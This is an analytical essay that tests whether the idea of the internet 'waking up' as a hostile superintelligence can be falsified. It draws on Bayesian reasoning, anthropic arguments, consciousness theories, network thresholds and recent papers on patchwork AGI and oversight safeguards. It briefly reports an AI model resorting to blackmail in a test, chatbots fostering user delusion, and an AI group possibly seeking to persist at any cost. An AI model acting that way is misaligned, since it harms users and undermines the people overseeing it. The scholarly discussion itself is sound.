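| 2% | 0.55 | 35% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 49% | about 3,000 |

The starting probability of 50% means even odds between that version and no awakening at all. For the 2% version, thirty quiet years turn odds of 1 to 1 into 0.55 to 1, a probability of about 35%. The quiet years therefore count heavily only against the high-rate version. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is one in a thousand has learned almost nothing since the 1990s, and several more quiet generations would add little evidence.

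Even odds are a generous estimate for a story that requires five claims to be true. Someone who initially gave the 2% version a 3% chance should now give it about 1.7%.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. The internet of the mid-1990s was tiny by present standards, so if size or connectivity matters, the risk was much lower then, and most of the evidence comes from the most recent years. If waking requires a threshold, the chance is zero until the network crosses it, and the quiet years before that are not evidence against the story. If the threshold is always placed a little beyond the present network, the story again has no deadline.

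### Whether survivors may count the quiet years

The calculation also assumes that the people doing it may treat their own survival as evidence, which is controversial. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that wiped out all observers, so survivors study a biased sample of possible histories. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of possible catastrophes that their records could never contain.

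The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Of the histories that still contain people, the share that includes the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the share is 1 in 11, or about 9%. An estimate based on those histories would therefore understate the true chance of 50% by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly end humanity.

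The paper deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and mentions AI only in a list of man-made risks, but its reasoning also applies to the awakening story. If every awakening is fatal, Q is zero, and anyone alive after thirty years will have seen no awakening, whether the yearly chance was 10% or 0.1%. The figures 0.04, 0.55 and 0.97 would then no longer help us tell the versions apart.

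In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that survivors may make the update. He starts with an analogy that seems to support the opposite view. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only large fish. She learns little about small fish from her catch, because she could not have caught any. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. Thomas concludes that only what the evidence supports matters, not whether she could have had different evidence.

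He then imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived any disaster on Earth. Both know that life on Earth has lasted for many generations and how many supervolcanoes have erupted. Jill can treat these facts as evidence about the chance of an eruption, just as she would treat a run of coin tosses as evidence about the coin. The only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", which has no bearing on the chance of an eruption.

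Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it applies to a different question. Someone who already knows that P is one half and that life survived should expect few eruptions in the record. But someone estimating P from the record must also count the survival itself, which is strong evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

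He applies the same reasoning to a model in which the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is constant. This is the quiet-years calculation with a much longer record. Humans have lasted about 200,000 years, which supports a yearly chance of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than it supports a chance of seven in 100,000.

The crux is what a person should believe before learning who or where they are. Thomas holds that people should match their expectations to the known chances in normal situations, and let the answers for someone who has no idea who they are fall where they may. Some theories of self-locating belief give that strange situation priority, and he expects this step to attract objections. His position still seems the better one. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty trained marksmen is right to suspect that they meant to miss, even though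 he could not have been around to observe the alternative. (The example is the philosopher John Leslie's.)

The dispute concerns only versions of the awakening story in which an awakening certainly kills everyone. In Clarke's version, many people survive to witness the network's awakening. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the years without an awakening are useless as evidence about the fatal versions, but this doesn't make those versions more likely.

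They also describe how to get around the problem by studying the cause of a disaster instead of counting past ones. Astronomers can tell that a collision between Earth and a black hole is unlikely without any record of an earlier one, because they know roughly how many heavy objects there are in this part of the galaxy. The equivalent for a waking network would be knowing which arrangements of computers can produce a mind.

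### The charge of unfalsifiability

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the most direct recent charge of unfalsifiability, against the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That argument is about AI that companies build by training, and neither side is discussing an internet that wakes up. The three also have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they open by reporting that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

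They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But if a theory of how training works makes predictions only about future superintelligences, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models that would be easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

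Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in an online appendix, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail in a test and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say one would expect such cases if training gives AI "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human, so the cases fit human-like drives better.

This reply is in tension with the essay's title, which calls the theory unfalsifiable. The essay also argues that the theory would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If friendly behaviour counts against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable, and the dispute is over how strongly the evidence counts. That is a better dispute to have, but the evidence must be updated as AI systems change, and the essay describes them as they were in November 2025.

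The best illustration from Barnett and colleagues is a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies alone are compatible with both generosity and a plot to poison everyone. Barnett and colleagues say the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They are right because people have met a great many coworkers and almost none were poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent systems, so the two sides disagree about the starting probability.

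Another objection, from a reader who replied to the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case a logical argument may be the only warning available. The objection is fair, but it means the warning depends entirely on the argument's premises. People can often check those separately when they cannot check the conclusion.

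The charge fits the awakening story better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, its actual target. They name a cause, training, that researchers can examine in existing systems. The awakening story names no comparable process, so it is hard to say which present-day measurement would count against it.

Even so, a claim is not false just because it is hard to test. Häggström made this point in 2017 against Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, two computer scientists in Gothenburg who dismissed arguments about superintelligence as showing a "mere logical possibility". He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little Popper, likes the asymmetry in the swan example, and finds a similar asymmetry in any dispute, always one that puts the whole burden of proof on the other side.

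Häggström sets out two hypotheses. One is that superintelligence is hard and that human technology will not reach it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck. The other is that it is relatively easy and within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. Lappin and Dubhashi, as Häggström describes them, treated the first as the default until somebody built a superintelligence. He imagines a dogmatist on the other side who says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, and that everyone should assume it is within reach until somebody shows what the obstacle is. Both demands are arbitrary. Häggström recommends treating the two hypotheses symmetrically and looking at the evidence for each.

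Dubhashi also said that he didn't take into account the chance of a black hole at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had given strong arguments that this chance is small, while nobody had done the equivalent work for superintelligence.

This defence helps the awakening story less than it may seem to. Treating two hypotheses by the same standards does not mean giving them equal probability, and a story that needs five conditions to hold starts out much less probable than its denial. Häggström's hypotheses are also about what human technology can achieve. He allows that "extreme luck" could produce superintelligence even if it is hard to achieve, and a network that became superintelligent without anyone trying might well be a case of such luck. So evidence that engineers can build a superintelligence is not by itself evidence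 that one can arise by accident.

### Faith, films and whether the debate is legitimate

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, and Alexander Bringsjord make the harsher accusation that believers in the singularity are fideists, people whose belief rests on faith alone. They apply a scheme for classifying why people believe in things that are "at once weighty and unseen". Such a belief can rest on rational argument, observation or faith, and they find neither of the first two behind belief in the singularity. They add that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

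Commenters in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that believers are not relying on faith if they have offered arguments that a critic feels the need to debunk. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has gaps, but it has premises and a conclusion, and a person who accepts it for those reasons may be mistaken without relying on faith. The accusation of faith is stronger against someone who believes that the internet will wake up because it is large and complicated.

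Eden defends the debate about superintelligence partly by excluding the awakening story from it. He argues that critics have too often refused the debate by attacking film plots, which he calls "pulp" singularities and does not consider scientific hypotheses. He says nearly all the serious writers reject the robot uprising, and he describes the spontaneous emergence of hostile AI as anthropomorphic, irrational and "hence highly implausible". The risks these writers do discuss come from indifference, as when people flatten an anthill to build a motorway.

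He is right about the hostility, but his argument does not cover an accidental network that is merely indifferent. Coming from a film also doesn't make a claim untestable. With a deadline and a definition of "wake up", a film plot could be as falsifiable as anything in his volume.

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) asks whether people can "know the ways of the omniscient" when they reason about superintelligent systems. He still thinks the subject deserves discussion, even by those who find a singularity very unlikely, because they could be wrong and the stakes are very high. This is a good reason for some people to spend some time on it, but it can't settle how much, because the same argument applies to any imaginable catastrophe. Settling that requires comparing probabilities, which is possible only if parts of the story can be tested against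 evidence.

### The digitised ending

One part of the digitised ending is easy to measure. Mind uploading would require a very detailed brain scan, and neuroscientists already publish connectomes, which are maps of an animal's nerve cells and their connections. The first complete one, in 1986, covered a worm with 302 nerve cells. In 2023 a team mapped the brain of a fruit-fly larva, with about 3,000 nerve cells and 548,000 connections. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections.

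A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many as the adult fly's, and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Scientists have mapped small pieces of larger brains. A map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and its images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain has more than a million times that volume, so imaging one at the same resolution would take nearly two billion terabytes. In the story, a machine does this for eight billion people.

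Forty years after mapping the worm's connectome, researchers still cannot derive all of the worm's behaviour from its wiring, partly because the wiring does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. But experiments can close these gaps. For example, researchers can compare how a simulated fly and a real one respond to sugar. If somebody predicts that uploading will be possible in ten years, others can check whether the maps and simulations are improving fast enough.

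No such comparison settles whether an uploaded person has survived. Suppose a machine scans a woman named Anna, destroying her brain, and starts a simulation that has all her memories. The simulation says that it is Anna and that the procedure worked. It would say this whether Anna had survived or had died and been replaced by a perfect replica, so the likelihood ratio of its claim is 1. Her friends could question the simulation for years without changing that, because they would be measuring how closely it resembles her.

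Suppose next that the machine runs the scan twice. Two simulations now claim to be Anna, and they soon begin to differ. Some philosophers conclude that neither can be Anna, since one person can't be two people, and that a single copy would therefore not have been Anna either. Derek Parfit concluded from such puzzles that people should not care about strict identity, and that the right sort of psychological continuity is enough. Others think survival depends on the method, so Moravec's gradual replacement of brain tissue might preserve a person where a sudden scan would not. More precise scanners would not help decide between these views, since they all accept the same facts about the scan.

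Two observers could watch a machine digitise everyone on Earth, agree about every cell and every line of code, and still disagree about whether it had saved humanity or destroyed it. More time and better records would not settle that disagreement, though they would help with a missing deadline or a lack of past cases. Anyone testing the digitised ending has to define survival beforehand, and the test is only as good as that definition.

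### An observation for each claim

The story is easier to test as five separate claims. Good evidence against any one of them is enough to refute the whole story, but evidence for one does little to support the others. The table lists observations that would bear on each claim. People could look for most of them now, in existing networks.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
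|---|---|---|
| The mind arises from a network | A network solves a wide range of problems that no program on it can solve alone, and loses the ability when engineers cut the links | Engineers trace the ability to one program that happens to run on the network, or networks keep growing with no new general ability |
| Nobody intended it | The records of the people who built and ran the parts show no attempt to produce such a mind | Budgets, training records or designs show that somebody was trying to build one |
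| It arrives abruptly | Repeated tests of the same network show a jump from little general ability to far beyond human ability within days or months | The scores climb through the levels in between over several years |
| It is generally superintelligent and has goals of its own | It outperforms the best people at unfamiliar tasks in nearly every field, and keeps pursuing an aim that nobody gave it | It excels in only a few fields, or it stops when it has finished the tasks that people set |
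| It destroys or digitises humanity | It makes a serious attempt that people survive, such as taking control of weapons or forcibly scanning brains; a fully successful attempt to kill everyone would leave no human witness | An awakened network has the means to do either and leaves people alone for a long time; whether digitised people have survived remains a philosophical question |

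## Could connecting computers be enough to make a mind?

The simplest argument that a network could become a mind is about size. In a 2012 book on consciousness, Koch multiplied the several billion computers on the planet by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each and got, according to Slate, about 10^18 transistors. He put the number of synapses in a human brain, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another, at about 10^15, a thousand times fewer. Other estimates of the synapses are nearer 10^14, which widens the gap. The number of transistors has also grown since then. One of Nvidia's recent AI processors has about 200 billion, so five million of them would match Koch's total for the whole planet.

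The count leaves out almost everything that matters. It would be the same if every computer were switched off and disconnected from the others. It equates a transistor, which is a switch, with a synapse, which changes its strength with experience. It also ignores the wiring. A nerve cell in the cortex typically receives signals from thousands of others, while a logic gate on a chip receives them from a handful.

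The human brain provides good evidence that having many connected parts is not enough to make a mind. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that the cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells and apparently has little to do with consciousness. People who lose most of it to a stroke slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they don't report that their experience has dimmed. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently of one another. A few billion connected computers work in much the same way, since most of them are running tasks for their own users.

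Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, compared communication as well as storage. Writing when the internet was by his count 37 years old, he thought its communication power was approaching that of the cerebral cortex. He also saw a similar layout. Any two nerve cells in the cortex have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being directly connected, so signals travel through intermediate areas, much as data travels through hubs on the internet. But airlines use hubs too, because direct links between all pairs of places would be too expensive. The resemblance shows that brains and the internet have solved the same traffic problem, but not that they do the same thing with the information they carry.

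The philosopher Daniel Dennett partly agreed with Koch. He told Slate that the internet was the right kind of stuff to serve as the physical basis of a planetary mind, but that it was "unlikely in the extreme" to be conscious. The connections in brains are organised to serve specific purposes, and he questioned whether a network designed for entirely different purposes would happen to be organised the same way. The physicist Sean Carroll added that natural selection had shaped brains over millions of generations, and he could see nothing similar pushing the internet towards consciousness.

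Training an AI model is somewhat like that process, but a company trains a particular model, on purpose and at great expense. Nobody trains the internet as a whole, so Dennett and Carroll's objection, which was only ever to the idea of a mind arising by accident, still applies.

### Integrated information

Koch was relying on more than size. He favours integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts. Tononi and Koch start from features of experience that they consider self-evident, including its unity. Someone who reads "HONEYMOON", for example, sees one word rather than having separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON".

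The theory's measure of integration is a number called Φ (the Greek letter phi). In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take a system in its present state and work out how far that state constrains what the system's own past and future states could be.
2. Divide the system in two wherever the division makes the least difference.
3. Measure how much of the original causal structure the division destroys. That is Φ, and it is zero if some division destroys nothing.
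4. Repeat this for every overlapping candidate, larger and smaller. Only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

On this view, it doesn't matter whether a system is made of nerve cells or silicon. Koch also regards consciousness as a fundamental property of the universe, like mass. He thinks a system is conscious if it is complex enough and has the right connections, so he said of the internet, "Could it be conscious? In principle, yes it can."

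The fourth step makes it harder for a network to count as conscious. Tononi and Koch consider two people in conversation. Each affects the other, so together they form a system with some integration, but far less than there is inside either head. There are therefore two minds and no third one made of both. In a small worked model, five clusters each have a Φ of 0.19, while the system they form together has only 0.03 and so has no experience of its own. By this standard, however large the internet grew, it would not be conscious unless it was more integrated as a whole than any of its parts.

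If that ever happened, it would happen all at once. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the roughly 200 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. In reverse, a single extra connection could turn two minds into one. This is the nearest thing in the scientific literature to the threshold that Clarke's telephone engineers had in mind. According to the theory, conscious systems can't overlap, so the two smaller minds stop existing when the larger one appears. If Vinge's network of computers and their users woke up in this sense, the users would no longer be conscious as individuals.

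The threshold concerns only experience. Tononi and Koch think a cortex could be conscious while its neurons were barely firing, so a newly conscious network might do nothing.

### The theory's verdict on ordinary computers

Two years after Koch's remarks about the internet, he and Tononi concluded that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly as people do. They suspect that each component in an ordinary computer interacts directly with too few others, so that under the theory the machine counts as many tiny systems with very low Φ. Software doesn't change this. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer that runs it.

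In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch, develop the argument with pairs of small systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, a basic computer runs a stored program that simulates the other system so exactly that the two are functionally equivalent. Findlay and colleagues apply the theory to both and find that they don't have the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. A computer could therefore reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's nerve cells, without reproducing the person's experience.

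Integrated information theory rules out minds in a certain type of machine, but not in all silicon hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural one. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, since it implies that some current AI systems are already at least slightly conscious and that engineers could design others with as much consciousness as they liked. The two readings are compatible because Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, so a computer could contain many such traces without having what we would normally call a mind.

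The internet consists of conventional computers, including the routers that connect them. It could be an exception to the verdict only if the links between machines integrated them more tightly than the circuits inside each machine do, but those links are far slower and carry far less data. So Koch's "in principle" still holds for some imaginable network, though he has since helped write the case against today's internet.

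The same reasoning applies to the story's ending, in which people are digitised. If the theory is right and a machine uploaded everyone into ordinary computers, the simulations would talk and remember like the people they replaced but have almost no conscious experience.

### A theory under dispute

Many researchers don't accept this theory. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that 124 consciousness scientists and philosophers published an open letter in September 2023 calling it "pseudoscience". A group of critics who sign as "IIT-Concerned" later argued that its core claims are untestable even in principle, in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025). Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues published a reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025), in the same journal. In the abstract, which the QStr–IIT Summer School posted, they describe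 the theory as accounting for consciousness in "objective, testable terms" and blame the hostility on a crisis in the rival view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assess the pseudoscience charge and look for lessons the field could draw from the dispute.

Some of the theory's predictions have passed tests. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response. The response is widespread and varied in conscious people, but stays local or spreads uniformly in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. By 2014, an index of this complexity had fallen with the loss of consciousness in every person tested. That supports a link between integration and consciousness in human brains, which other theories can also accommodate. It is much weaker evidence that integration is consciousness, or that the theory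 is right about computers. The pulse test is a stand-in for Φ, which nobody has computed for a real brain or computer.

Questioning a machine could not settle the matter either, because in Findlay and colleagues' pairs the conscious system and its simulation are built to give the same answers. Tononi and Koch propose testing the theory first on people's own waking and sleeping, where they are confident of the facts, and then extending it to harder cases. That is ordinary scientific practice, but going from a sleeping person to a data centre is a large extrapolation.

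Koch has written in Scientific American that the two dominant theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, lead to opposing conclusions about machines. In global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A computer could presumably imitate this, but someone would have to show that the internet does so, and most internet traffic passes between just two machines. Rejecting integrated information theory also means giving up Koch's particular reason for suspecting that the internet might be conscious.

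Sejnowski asked how anyone would know if the internet became aware of itself, given that people can't be sure which other animals are conscious. He even wondered whether it already was. There is still no good way to tell whether the internet has experiences. Researchers could send a pulse of data through it and measure the echoes, but they have calibrated that sort of test only on brains. Sejnowski also remarked that the internet answers only the questions people think to ask it, and wondered whether it might one day ask its own. That ability would be easier to detect than experience, because people could read the questions.

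### More control, by degrees

Francis Heylighen, who studies consciousness and AI at the Free University of Brussels, regards consciousness as a set of mechanisms that make information processing more efficient by controlling which of the brain's processes get the most resources (Brooks, 2009, *Unknown internet 2*). In his view, a network would become conscious through gradual improvements in this kind of control, without any sudden leap. A self-aware internet, in this sense, would constantly reorganise itself and fill the gaps in its knowledge.

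Heylighen's account has an advantage over Φ, because engineers could tell whether a network was controlling its resources. But if control over resources is all there is to consciousness, then a thermostat that controls which room gets the heat is a little conscious, and so is an operating system that allocates the processor among programs. Many philosophers would answer that Heylighen has described something useful but left out experience.

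Heylighen thought it could happen within a decade if people put as much effort into it as they had put into social networking sites. The decade ended in 2019, but nobody made that effort, so the forecast hasn't failed. One suggestion in Brooks's article, requiring the network to monitor the gaps in its knowledge and do something about them, would be a deliberate design decision. Heylighen also expected that people "would not notice a whole lot of a difference, initially". In his version, therefore, the network still becomes a mind, but deliberately and gradually, and without a catastrophe. Goertzel, whom Brooks also interviewed, thought humanity's prospects would probably be better with a coherent and purposeful internet mind than without one.

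### Critical density

Peter Russell's ten billion people and the switches in Clarke's story are both examples of the idea that something new appears once there are enough parts or connections. Around 1960, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out the mathematics of a version of this idea for random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link.

Let c be the average number of links per node, and let S be the share of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster. A node is outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In a large random network, a node has on average cS links into the cluster, and the chance that it has none is e^(−cS). The share outside is also 1 − S, so

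S = 1 − e^(−cS).

The value S = 0 always solves this equation, and up to c = 1 it is the only solution. The nodes then form many small clusters, none of which contains a noticeable share of them. Above c = 1, a second solution gives the size of a giant cluster. S is 0.18 when c is 1.1, 0.58 when c is 1.5 and 0.80 when c is 2.

Suppose a million computers have 450,000 links among them. The average number of links per computer, c, is then 0.9, and the largest cluster contains roughly a thousand machines. If another 100,000 links are added at random, c rises to 1.1 and the largest cluster grows to about 176,000 machines. No single link makes a remarkable difference, and the share of computers in the largest cluster grows smoothly from zero, but someone who watched only that cluster would see it appear suddenly.

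So connection can appear abruptly, but this only means that every machine in the cluster has a path to every other. The equation doesn't describe what the machines send. Epidemiologists use the same equation to calculate the share of a population that a simple epidemic eventually infects, with c as the average number of people each case would infect at the start. An epidemic also has a sharp threshold, so a system can cross one without being able to think.

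The internet also crossed this threshold long ago. A machine is on the internet only if it can reach the rest, so the giant cluster has existed for as long as the internet has. If connecting computers were enough to make a mind, one would have appeared decades ago. Someone could argue that a mind needs a higher density of connections, but the random network doesn't support that claim.

### Bostrom's missing ingredient

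In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom comes closer than most careful writers to endorsing the idea of a waking internet, in a passage about a web that lacks one crucial ingredient. The surrounding text is more cautious. He first raises the objection that machine intelligence is hard enough to achieve through deliberate engineering, so it is implausible that it would arise spontaneously.

Bostrom then changes the story to meet the objection, so that the internet need not become superintelligent by chance. Many people might spend many years improving search algorithms, data formats, autonomous software agents and the rules by which those agents interact, until the improvements together form the basis of a more unified intelligence. The last ingredient is then added to this basis. Bostrom adds that this scenario converges with another route to superintelligence, building artificial general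 intelligence.

That concession undercuts most of the first claim, because the connections supply computing power and data while engineers supply the rest. He doesn't name the last ingredient, so readers can't learn from the passage what to watch for. But he was right about the direction of the work. Companies have since built the software agents and the rules for their interactions, and some AI researchers now take a later version of his scenario seriously.

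### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, before any single system has it. Unlike Clarke's switches, each agent in this network can already read, plan, write code or use tools.

Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent divides up the assignment and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone, so the ability belongs to the group.

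Agents differ in this way partly because developers give them different tools and partly because the software around a model often improves it at one kind of task at the expense of others. The most capable model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Standard protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, let agents find tools and data, and others let them deal directly with one another. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

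They expect the density of the network, and so the intelligence of the patchwork, to depend on how easily businesses can replace human work with agents. If that stays expensive and awkward, the network stays sparse, but if standards remove almost all of the cost and difficulty, its complexity could rise very quickly.

They leave open whether the change would be gradual or sudden. It would be gradual if skills simply accumulated. It could be sudden if a person or an automated process introduced a better orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to the right agents with the right tools. The new program would let agents combine skills they already had. They also think a central orchestrator might not be necessary, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another.

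The random network shows how such a jump might work. Suppose a task needs ten different skills, each held by one agent somewhere in the network, and the group can do the task only if all ten agents are in the largest cluster. If S is the share of agents in that cluster, the chance of this is S^10. That is about 0.5% with 1.5 links per agent, 10% with 2 links, and 54% with 3 links. Doubling the number of links therefore takes the group from nearly always failing to succeeding about half the time. This example is invented, and it assumes that agents who can reach one another also know how to cooperate, which is a large part of the difficulty. In it, a threshold in connection produces a threshold in ability because the agents already had the skills.

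A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose several things to measure. The basic sign is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents deal with each other and look for a stable, busy sub-network that is becoming an "intelligence core". If the change is continuous, observers would have to watch the trend rather than rely on a single threshold.

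This is a far better test than anything the awakening story provides, but it would be hard to carry out. Operators delete, restart and copy agents, and agents create sub-agents, so a list of the members goes out of date. The agents would also belong to many companies, and no outsider could see all their dealings. Partly for this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to work in controlled markets with tamper-proof records, though they acknowledge that much of what this requires does not exist yet.

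Their hypothesis also matters most if groups of agents become general before any single model does. Part of their case is that individual agents can't manage long tasks. They cite the time horizon of models on software tasks, which is measured by how long the work takes a person and was under three hours for most models. METR, the research organisation behind that measure, has since estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving at that rate, a company may build AGI as a single model before a patchwork of agents forms.

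### Do assembled specialists count as intelligent?

Some researchers would deny that a patchwork is intelligent, however much it can do. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist uses one inverse-square law for gravity, electricity and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding parts.

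Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail the same test. He cites a classic experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who took a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. When they read the story as part of a memory exercise, only 3 of 15 found the answer. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, and all of them found it.

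Human experts are often no more flexible. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and better bridge players have more trouble than weaker ones when someone changes the rules arbitrarily. Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large stock of specialised responses. He argues that if people count as intelligent on that basis, so should an "archipelago of experts" made of millions of specialised modules.

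He makes a good case that a lack of unifying principles doesn't disqualify a system, but it is less clear that a collection of specialised modules can reach general intelligence. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can retrain as a cardiologist, whereas a network with no module for a new kind of problem has to acquire one somehow. Beyond general intelligence, the awakening story requires superhuman performance on unfamiliar tasks, where a stock of specialised responses is weakest. It also requires goals, and connecting a group of experts doesn't by itself give them a common goal.

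### Groups with aims of their own

A group can acquire aims that its members lack. Tomašev and colleagues, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, both draw on the work of Christian List and Philip Pettit, philosophers who treat some organisations as agents in their own right. A group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. For example, suppose three AI agents run an investment fund, which buys a company if it is both cheap and well managed. The first agent thinks the company is both. The second thinks it is cheap but badly managed, and the third thinks it is well managed but expensive. Two of the three would not buy. But if the fund votes on each question separately, "cheap" and "well managed" each win by two to one, and the fund buys the company.

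This can happen even if nobody in the fund is deceitful or conscious and the fund itself feels nothing. The fund's policy depends on the voting rule as much as on the voters, so checking each agent separately would not reveal what the fund will do. But somebody wrote the voting rule and set the aim of making money. Much more would be needed for the fund to develop an aim that nobody gave it, such as staying in existence at any cost.

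Genewein and colleagues, who also work mostly at Google DeepMind, begin where the patchwork paper ends, with agents that are already AGIs, and ask how they could become superintelligent. Group agency is one of four routes they consider, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and recursive self-improvement. They would call a system superintelligent only if it could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster.

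They give reasons to think that AI groups could outgrow human ones. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others. An AGI chief executive might, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. Agents can also be copies of one another with the same goals, which removes some of the usual obstacles to cooperation.

But copies bring less variety, and human groups gain much of their strength from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. They think the gains of today's AI groups often come from doing many things at once rather than from real specialisation. In their table of routes, they also describe emergence in complex systems, including groups of agents, as "poorly understood", and this route depends on emergence.

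Both papers keep parts of the awakening story and drop others.

| Claim in the story | Tomašev and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The mind arises from a network | Keep it for general intelligence, in a network of agents that are already capable | Keep it for superintelligence, in groups of agents that are already AGIs |
| Nobody intended it | Keep it for the whole in the case that worries them most; people build every part | Make it optional: someone may design the group, or market forces may produce it |
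| It arrives abruptly | Leave it open, and allow that there may be no moment of arrival | Leave it open: ability might grow in proportion to the size and speed of the group, or faster |
| It is generally superintelligent and has goals of its own | Expect roughly human-level generality first, with superintelligence possible later; the group may have aims that its members lack | Keep both as possibilities |
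| It destroys or digitises humanity | Drop it as a prediction, while warning of catastrophic risks | Drop it as a prediction, and doubt that a superintelligence could certainly upload brains |

Neither paper's argument depends on the network being conscious, so the long dispute over Φ doesn't affect them. Tomašev and colleagues are writing about a large-scale future network. It is a separate question whether existing networks, such as the AI agents on the social network Moltbook, show any of the signs they describe.

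Every agent in a patchwork has an owner, and Tomašev and colleagues base their safeguards on this. They want each agent to have an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading among agents if, for example, one group began to monopolise computing power. Agents might also have to post a deposit before taking on high-risk work, and lose it if they behaved maliciously.

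## Models of runaway improvement

Good expected each machine to design a better one, but he didn't say how much better. Economists and computer scientists usually fill this gap with an equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached:

dI/dt = cI^p

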